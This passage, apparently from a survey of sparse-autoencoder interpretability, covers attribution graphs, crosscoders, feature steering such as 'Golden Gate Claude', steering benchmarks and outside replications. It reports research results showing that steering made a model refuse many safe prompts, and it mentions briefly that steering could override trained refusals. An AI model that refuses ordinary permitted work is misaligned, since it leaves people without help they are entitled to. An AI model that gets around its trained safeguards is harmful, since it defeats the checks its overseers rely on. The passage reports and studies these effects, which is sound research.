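These features might simply be active whenever a text is about Bryant and affect any answer about him. To check this, the researchers asked Sonnet for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected next word was "Boston" (for the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivals and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if Sonnet uses them to work out the state.

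For both the John prompt and the first Bryant prompt, the team ablated every active feature to check the faster methods:

| Ranking features by | Correlation with ablation effect (both prompts) | Top ten features that are also in the top ten by ablation (Bryant prompt) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 0.12 | 3 |
| Attribution | 0.81 | 8 |

On the Bryant prompt, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Someone who looked at only the most active features would have missed most of the steps.

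Templeton and colleagues admitted that the Bryant question was "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different comparison word, the method sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or places in general, and these features may only push the model towards naming a city. On some other prompts, the features mostly described the input or the output and showed no intermediate steps. The correlations come from only two prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well attribution works elsewhere.

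All five features come from the same layer, so ablation shows that each one matters but not that the Lakers feature led to the California feature. To establish the order, researchers need features from several layers.

### Concepts spread over several layers

The team suspected that, for the uninformative prompts, the important steps happened before or after the middle layer. Early results from autoencoders at other layers revealed steps of other computations. But a separate autoencoder for every layer would not solve cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a feature.

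Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, explained why this might be common. Suppose two successive layers add $m_1$ and $m_2$ to the residual stream. If the first layer changes the stream only a little, the second receives almost the same input, and the result is

$$\mathbf{x}+m_1(\mathbf{x})+m_2\bigl(\mathbf{x}+m_1(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\;\approx\;\mathbf{x}+m_1(\mathbf{x})+m_2(\mathbf{x}).$$

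The two layers then act almost like one wide layer, so a feature can easily end up split between them.

A feature that stays in the residual stream causes a different problem, because the autoencoder at each layer learns its own copy. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features where a person would want to see three.

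Their solution was the crosscoder, an autoencoder that reads and reconstructs many layers at once. In its basic form, it adds up evidence from every layer to compute one set of feature activations:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{l}\mathbf{W}^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{l}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\Bigr),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{l}=\mathbf{W}^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

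A feature has one activation but can have a different direction in each layer. This flexibility mattered because most features' directions changed substantially from layer to layer.

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. Many features also built up gradually over several layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but a single layer could also create a feature that later layers amplify. The researchers presented this work as preliminary.

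### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) traced connections between features by replacing a model's MLP layers with a related design, the cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

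To explain the model's next word on a prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph:

1. They run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values from that run. They do the same for the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
3. They add "error nodes" to make up for everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct.
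4. They compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. They remove the parts of the graph with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

The connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which the target's input grows with it. This is the 2024 attribution formula with a later feature in place of the logit difference. Because the researchers have fixed the other nonlinear parts, the contributions add up exactly to the target's input, before its activation threshold applies.

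With the error nodes included, the graph's version of the model gives exactly the same output as the original. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes absorb every discrepancy. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the replacement without error nodes. On an 18-layer model, their largest transcoder, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

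*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with 30 million features across all layers. In one example, which closely resembles the Bryant question, Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

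Another graph showed the model planning a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the next line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

### How often the graphs work

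The Haiku study reported that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in these cases, the researchers thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also expected a safety audit based on the graphs to miss important problems.

Many of the failures involve attention. Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it can trace information from one token to another but can't show why the model attended to the source token. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because it was attending to the "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't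 trace why Haiku refused.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and it answers when features for familiar people suppress them. Feature splitting affects transcoders too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They often grouped related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

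It is harder to tell whether the transcoder reaches its output in the same way as the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues relied most on changes in the model's final output, because their method of changing features guarantees some of the agreement inside the network.

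*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a paper on locating knowledge in these graphs, cites a February 2026 post by Lange and colleagues whose title puts the criticism more strongly: cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits. The training penalty suggests one way this could happen. In Anthropic's version, each active feature adds

$$\lambda\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert\,a\bigr)$$

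to the loss, where $a$ is its activation, $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contains its directions in all layers, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. This can never exceed $\lambda$, however many layers the feature writes to. Suppose a model recognises Dallas in an early layer and works out Texas in a later one. A transcoder with a feature for each pays up to $2\lambda$. If the Dallas feature writes the later layer's output as well, the cost is at most $\lambda$, but the Texas step disappears from the graph. The "Sacramento" experiment is good evidence that Haiku really does use a Texas step. It can't rule out missing steps in other graphs, or show that the direct connection from Dallas to Austin exists in the model itself.

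### Later versions

Anthropic addressed the attention problem in July 2025 with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues), which explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had already introduced a public library for building graphs on open models.

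The method is now fairly quick to run once someone has trained the transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used graphs to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. Both studies used a separate transcoder for each layer. Such transcoders can't combine the parts of a feature that several layers compute, but they have the advantage that they can't skip steps by writing directly to later layers.

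*DifFRACT* (2026) applied circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1 and tested its transcoders without error nodes. When the transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs under study, the images kept their composition and style, but textures and small objects changed.

Researchers may be able to trace these steps without transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, which requires no extra training. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

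## Steering the model with features, and Golden Gate Claude

Ablation removes a feature to find out what it contributes. Templeton and colleagues also turned features up, usually far beyond the values they reach in ordinary text, and watched how Sonnet's answers changed. They did this mainly to test whether they had labeled the features correctly. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, forcing it on while Sonnet answers an unrelated question should bring the bridge into the answer. Within days of publishing the paper, Anthropic put one of these altered models online, and other researchers soon began testing whether steering with features was a good way to control a model.

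### How clamping works

The team changed the residual stream at the middle layer, where they had trained the dictionaries. At each token, they did the following:

1. They took the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and used the autoencoder to compute the feature activations and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
2. They subtracted the reconstruction from the original to get the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
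3. They replaced the activation of one feature with a chosen value $c$, left all the others alone, and rebuilt the vector.
4. They added the error back and ran the rest of the model on the result.

They repeated this at every token, in the user's question as well as in Sonnet's answer.

Without the last step, the reconstruction error would make Sonnet's answers worse even with no features changed, and that damage would be hard to separate from the effect of steering.

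The procedure is simpler than it looks. The decoder only adds up directions, so changing feature $i$ from $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ to $c$ changes the reconstruction by $(c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The vector that goes on to the later layers is therefore

$$\mathbf{x}' = \underbrace{\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{changed reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}}_{\text{error}} = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

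The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original vector plus a multiple of the steered feature's direction. Once someone has found a useful feature, they can steer with just its encoder weights and direction, without the millions of other features in the dictionary.

Suppose the bridge feature has a maximum activation of 8 and we clamp it to 10 times that, or 80. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping adds 80 units of its direction. On a mention of the bridge where the activation is already 6, it adds 74. Few tokens relate to the bridge, so clamping to a high value is nearly the same as adding the same vector at every token, and some later studies did that instead. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation, and clamping to a negative value pushes the vector in the opposite direction.

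### Why the values had to be so large

Templeton and colleagues expressed the clamped values as multiples of the highest activation seen in the autoencoder's training text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and the strength they needed varied by feature. They typically had to go outside the naturally occurring range to get interesting results.

They suspected that this was because they changed only one feature at a time, while a concept in real text usually activates several related ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the most active feature in the 34M dictionary is the one for that bridge. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A single feature may have to be set to an unnatural strength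 to make up for the missing ones.

At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The team didn't explain why, but the sizes involved suggest a reason. They had scaled the activation vectors to a typical length of $\sqrt{D}$, which would be 64 if the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions. Suppose also that a feature's maximum activation is 10 and that its direction is perpendicular to the original vector:

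| Feature clamped to | Length added | Cosine similarity of the new vector to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its maximum | 10 | 0.99 |
| 5 times its maximum | 50 | 0.79 |
| 10 times its maximum | 100 | 0.54 |
| 100 times its maximum | 1,000 | 0.06 |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values. At 100 times the maximum, the vectors for all tokens point in almost the same direction, so later layers can hardly distinguish the tokens, and the model might well repeat itself.

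### Golden Gate Claude

When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge in an answer that would not otherwise have included one. Both features were normally inactive on these prompts, as in the tests with the code features. Clamping other features changed Sonnet's manner, preferences and stated goals. Steering could also override refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

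Later in the week of the report, Anthropic let the public talk to the bridge version, "Golden Gate Claude", for 24 hours. Visitors to claude.ai could open it by clicking a Golden Gate logo on the right-hand side of the page. It brought up the bridge in reply to most queries, even when the bridge wasn't relevant. When asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. It would probably describe the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like. Anthropic warned users that this was only a research demonstration and might behave in unexpected or even jarring ways.

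Anthropic wanted people to see what interpretability research could do. The company said being able to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and stressed that it involved no role-play, hidden prompt instructions or finetuning. It suggested that with further research the same technique could help make models safer.

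Clamping is precise in that it moves the activations along one known direction in one layer, but its effects are much less precise. The feature is clamped whatever the topic, so it is just as strong in a conversation about tax law as in one about San Francisco. Someone who wanted a model to know more about the bridge, or to recommend it to tourists, would not want the bridge in a love story.

The demo is good evidence that the bridge direction affects Sonnet's output in the way its label suggests. But it doesn't show that this kind of steering requires a dictionary of 34 million features, since researchers had already steered smaller models along directions found by other means.

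### Seven comparisons with a simpler method

Templeton and colleagues made a small, informal comparison between steering with features and the usual alternative, steering vectors. To build a steering vector, researchers record the model's activations on some texts that contain a concept and some that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that they can add to the residual stream at any strength.

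The team took seven cases where feature steering had worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. For each, they built a "few-shot" steering vector from the same examples, using the middle-layer activations on the last token. If they had found the feature without negative examples, they wrote suitable ones. They then adjusted the strength of each vector by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the output turned to nonsense.

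| Result | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The steering vector worked about as well as the feature | Gender bias, agreement |
| Only the feature gave useful results | Secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI, making an illegal drug |

The result shows that a dictionary can sometimes get more out of one or two examples than simple subtraction can. A plausible reason is that two short texts differ in many ways besides the intended one, such as their wording, and the difference between their activations includes all of them. With a dictionary, the examples only have to identify the right feature, whose direction the autoencoder has already learned from a huge amount of text.

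The comparison can't show which method is better in general. It included only concepts for which feature steering worked, so it would have excluded any for which only the steering vector worked. The researchers also judged the outputs themselves, without a scoring system.

The small number of examples also matters. If the unintended differences between texts are random, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is only 1.4 for two pairs but about 8.5 for 72. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that people who want to steer a model can usually collect more examples, and that steering vectors might then work as well or better. They expected dictionaries to be valuable mainly because they can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

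### Side effects in a study of social bias

The first steering experiments were single conversations that the researchers had picked. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* used standard tests instead. The researchers chose 29 of Sonnet's features related to social bias and political ideology and varied their strength between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which asks questions about nine kinds of social bias, and added multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

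Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the scores for general ability, but outside that range the scores fell sharply. The researchers were surprised that this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. If the units match those of the original report, setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum was well outside this range.

Within the sweet spot, features did affect their own topics, but they affected others as well. These are the changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

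| Feature | Effect on its own topic | Effect on another topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |

The pro-life feature doesn't appear to be active in text about immigration. Yet it changed the answers about immigration far more than a feature specifically about immigration, which changed them by only 3.9%. In the May report, Templeton and colleagues had listed effects that diverge from a feature's activation pattern as one way researchers could be misled. They had not yet seen any evidence of this, but these results provided some five months later.

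The gender result also shows that we can't tell from a label such as "discrimination" whether turning up a feature will produce more or less discrimination. Turning up a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias raised Sonnet's bias score rather than making the model more careful, possibly because the model then emphasised gender too much.

Turning up either the "Neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. It didn't reduce accuracy on the bias questions, but the neutrality feature may have reduced it slightly.

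The study covered 29 features out of millions and used only ten sampled answers per question, so small effects are uncertain. The researchers also steered Sonnet while it was reading the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. They thought adding a large constant might put the model into states that are "ungrammatical" for it, and suggested multiplying features that are already active instead, or steering only when another feature is active.

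In a preliminary comparison, prompts written to shift the model's political answers had about as much effect as steering with features, and about as many side effects. The side effects may therefore not be specific to steering with features. But writing a prompt that works equally well takes much less work than training a dictionary of features.

### More refusals and lower scores

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft and EleutherAI tested whether steering could make a model refuse harmful requests more often. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small open model that had already had a lot of safety training, and trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on its sixth layer. To find a feature for refusal, they recorded which features were active while the model refused a single dangerous request. Fewer than 100 were active on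 at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to a high value on 250 other prompts and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

They then clamped this feature to 10 or 12. These are raw activation values, so they can't be compared with the multiples used for Sonnet. The refusal rates below come from the WildGuard benchmark. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
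| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

The steered model refused far more unsafe prompts, but at the higher setting its refusals of safe prompts rose even more, by 62 percentage points compared with 38 for unsafe ones. Its accuracy on MMLU fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

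The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it was losing marks by refusing questions, and found no refusals in its answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other option. Scores fell in all the main subject areas, including mathematics.

They also checked whether the damage was specific to refusal. Turning up a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy could lower the benchmark scores even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to a similar trade-off: refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80%, while MMLU fell from 68% to 59%. The damage seems to come from the steering method rather than from safety as a topic.

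Steering did help against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced their average success rate from 56% to 33%. The safety instruction reduced it to 29%, with almost no loss on the benchmarks.

O'Brien and colleagues used a small dictionary and noted that a larger one with narrower features might allow more precise steering. They also suggested steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. That would protect ordinary users from most of the damage, but the result would then depend on the classifier.

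### AxBench

Each of these studies used its own features and its own tests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of controlling a model on the same tasks. It used two layers each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. The 500 concepts per task came from the existing labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

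For methods that learn from examples, a language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five for the final score.

A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the instruction ($i$), and whether it was fluent ($u$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

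$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/u},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A perfect answer that ignores the concept scores nothing, and so does a response that only repeats the word "bridge". Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Finetuning with a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
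| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detecting and steering together | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations, like the few-shot vectors | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses a direction trained only to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the features on about 95% of concepts. The difference in means, which mostly failed in Anthropic's seven cases, beat them on 59%. These two results are compatible because the method had 72 examples of each kind here, instead of one or two. In both comparisons, the features had an advantage only when labelled examples were scarce. But Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training examples at less than one cent per concept.

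None of the methods that intervene on activations matched prompting on the larger model. This is not too surprising, because developers train models to follow instructions but not to cope with changes to their residual stream. For all these methods, stronger interventions also made the model worse at following the instruction.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the features performed poorly at least partly because of their labels. Small language models had written the labels automatically, and the labels often describe particular words when the feature may stand for something more abstract. So the researchers tried ignoring the labels and choosing features with the 144 examples. These features detected concepts much better, with a 92% chance of ranking a random text with the concept above one without it, up from 70% and compared with 94% for the difference in means. But the steering score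 fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so the features that best detect a concept are evidently not the best for steering.

### Better features and better strengths

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, built on this gap between detecting and producing. They distinguished input features, which track what the model is reading, from output features, which push it towards particular words. To tell whether a feature affects the output, they first found the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when applied directly to the model's vocabulary. Then they turned the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and looked at the best-ranked of these tokens. With rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they computed

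$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

with and without steering. The difference is the feature's output score, which takes only one or two runs of the model and no labelled data.

A feature in Gemma for the word "primary" had a high input score and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

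In a random sample of features, those in early layers mostly tracked the input and those in late layers mostly affected the output. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Sonnet's dictionaries describe its middle layer, so many of its features would probably steer less well than the famous ones. However, the output score is based on only a few specific words, and a middle-layer feature could influence the output in less direct ways.

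Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, as tested by Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
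| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain came before they filtered anything. At layer 31, about three quarters of it came from other differences between the two set-ups, perhaps including how they scaled the steering strength. Filtering alone raised the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting are averages over all 500 concepts. The higher average doesn't help a developer who needs one of the removed concepts.

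Other ways of choosing features also help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next tokens. This raised steering scores in all three models tested, with the largest relative gain in the smallest. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each feature was suitable for steering, based on descriptions of the text that activates it and the effect of turning it up. On 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, this did 23.2% better than using every feature, averaged over different degrees of filtering, and 30.5% better than filtering by output score. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than no filter in that test, so its success on the 9B model may not carry over to others.

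In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, they looked for features that were active in posts with the tag and inactive in others, and they kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose the strength separately for each feature, using 20 test responses at each strength they tried.

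At several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap almost closed on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features that match a human-made label well enough apparently tend to have the corresponding effect too.

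The comparison has two problems. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, and they count their individual tuning as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues say that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so tuning can't explain much of the difference. The second problem is that the LoRA score came from the old concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, which suggests that the tags were easier to write about. A fair test would train LoRA on the new concepts.

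The automatic judge also adds uncertainty to all the AxBench results. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that were clearly about the right topic or a closely related one but scored zero for including the concept. In a small trial, students tended to give somewhat higher marks than a language model.

Despite their better results, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research, for checking that a feature's label is right. Templeton and colleagues had used it this way in 2024.

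## What Anthropic withheld, and how outsiders repeated the work

Everything known about Claude 3 Sonnet's features comes from Anthropic, because nobody outside the company could read the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues said they withheld some details because Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They did not give the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer in place of Sonnet's own. They referred readers to *Core Views on AI Safety*, a general statement by the company, for more on how Anthropic weighs safety when it publishes research.

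| Published | Not published |
| --- | --- |
| The equations, the sparsity coefficient and the three dictionary sizes | The weights of the dictionaries |
| The general type of training text | The text itself and the number of tokens |
| The shape of the scaling laws | The compute budget |
| Limits, such as fewer than 300 active features per token | The exact values |
| Examples for selected features, and maps of their neighbours | A way to run the dictionaries on new text |

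The version Anthropic posted in May 2026, two years after the original, has the same gaps and doesn't mention any release of the autoencoders' weights, the training text or the compute figure. Releasing the weights would have revealed something about Claude 3 Sonnet's size, because each feature's direction has one number for every dimension of the model's residual stream.

The examples in the feature browser come from public sources. The team ran the dictionaries on two standard research collections, Common Crawl and The Pile without its "books3" part, and picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Clicking a feature's number shows text that activates it at different strengths. The team kept examples of the most hateful features out of the main text and did not link to examples of a general feature for harmful content, which they called "rather unpleasant". They also removed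 a real person's name from the false error message that Sonnet wrote when they increased the code-error feature's activation.

### Estimates of Sonnet's width

Without knowing the width of the residual stream, it is hard to judge how large a dictionary of 34 million features is. The outside researcher who had compared Anthropic's lists of safety-related features assumed that Sonnet had the same design as OpenAI's GPT-3, with about 12,000 dimensions. The three dictionaries would then have roughly 83, 333 and 2,833 features per dimension. These ratios surprised the researcher, because their own team had mostly used a ratio of 2 and Anthropic's previous study had focused on a ratio of 8.

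The researcher also estimated an upper limit. A prediction market put Claude 3 Opus, the larger model, at 1 to 2 trillion parameters, so Sonnet probably had no more than 1 trillion. A transformer of the GPT-3 type with $L$ layers and width $D$ has about $12LD^2$ parameters. With 96 layers, a width of 30,000 gives

$$12 \times 96 \times 30{,}000^2 \approx 1.04\ \text{trillion}.$$

One commenter thought Sonnet was probably closer in size to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which has a width of about 8,200. These are the ratios under each assumption, using the exact dictionary sizes:

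| Assumption | Width | 1M | 4M | 34M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the size of Llama 70B | 8,192 | 128 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Same width as GPT-3 | 12,288 | 85 | 341 | 2,731 |
| Upper limit | 30,000 | 35 | 140 | 1,118 |

The commenters also tried to estimate how many features such a model might have. One argument was that the number of things a model can store grows with the square of its width, which gives about 67 million for a width of 8,192 and would make a dictionary of 34 million reasonable. A second was that a dictionary needs about as many weights as the model has parameters, which gives only 8.5 million features. A third started from a guess that a 70-billion-parameter model memorises 6 billion bits of information. At 12 bits per feature, that gives 500 million features, although the person who suggested this doubted that larger dictionaries would ever find them all. The highest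 estimate is about 60 times the lowest, so we can't use these arguments to work out how much of Sonnet the dictionaries cover.

The compute is equally uncertain. The largest dictionary would have between 550 billion and 2 trillion weights under the three assumptions about width, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many tokens the team trained it on.

### What outsiders can't check

Readers can compare a label with the published examples, as Burget did for the "Rwanda" feature. They can't measure how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature misses a mention of the bridge, or search the 34M dictionary for the safety-related features that appeared only in the list from the 1M dictionary. They also can't train a second dictionary on Sonnet to see whether the same features appear again. They therefore have to trust Anthropic's figures for London boroughs, dead features and correlations with neurons.

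Other groups could still apply the method to other models. Finding understandable features there supports the general claim that sparse autoencoders work on large models, but it doesn't show whether any particular feature in Sonnet is labeled correctly.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

The closest independent test came the following month, when Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Like Anthropic's team, they found that the error fell as a power law when they increased compute, although their smallest autoencoders were off the trend. They went further by fitting a formula for the error of a dictionary with $n$ features, $k$ of them active on each token:

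$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The error here is the share of variance left unexplained once further training no longer reduces it. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives an error of about 28% for 1 million features and 23% for 16 million, so a dictionary 16 times as large may improve the reconstruction only modestly. An infinitely large dictionary would still leave about 18%, though the exact floor is an extrapolation.

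The GPT-4 dictionary also shows that a dictionary can have many millions of features without most of them being dead. Only 7% of its features were dead, whereas most of the features in Sonnet's largest dictionary were.

Their interpretability results were less encouraging. They wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better techniques, larger dictionaries and more training would solve the problem. Their result fits Anthropic's finding that labels describe strong activations better than weak ones.

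Gao and colleagues also pointed out that automated scores can be high even when an explanation is too broad. In an earlier study, one neuron responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. They expected the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Anthropic had used a similar score to compare Sonnet's features with its neurons, so some of those features may also be narrower than their explanations.

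Gao and colleagues set features in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, to zero one at a time and measured how widely each change spread across the model's scores for possible next tokens. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of these scores, while removing a single coordinate of the residual stream affected about 60%. This is independent evidence that features have fairly specific effects, and it doesn't depend on hand-picked examples of steering.

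Like Anthropic, OpenAI withheld its large dictionary, the GPT-4 autoencoder. It did release its code, the autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a viewer for the GPT-4 features.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Researchers outside the big companies needed dictionaries they could download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) described more than 400 for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B versions and a few layers of the 27B version. Two months later, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) added 256 for Llama 3.1 8B.

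| Model | Layers covered | Features per dictionary | Weights public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1 to 34 million | No |
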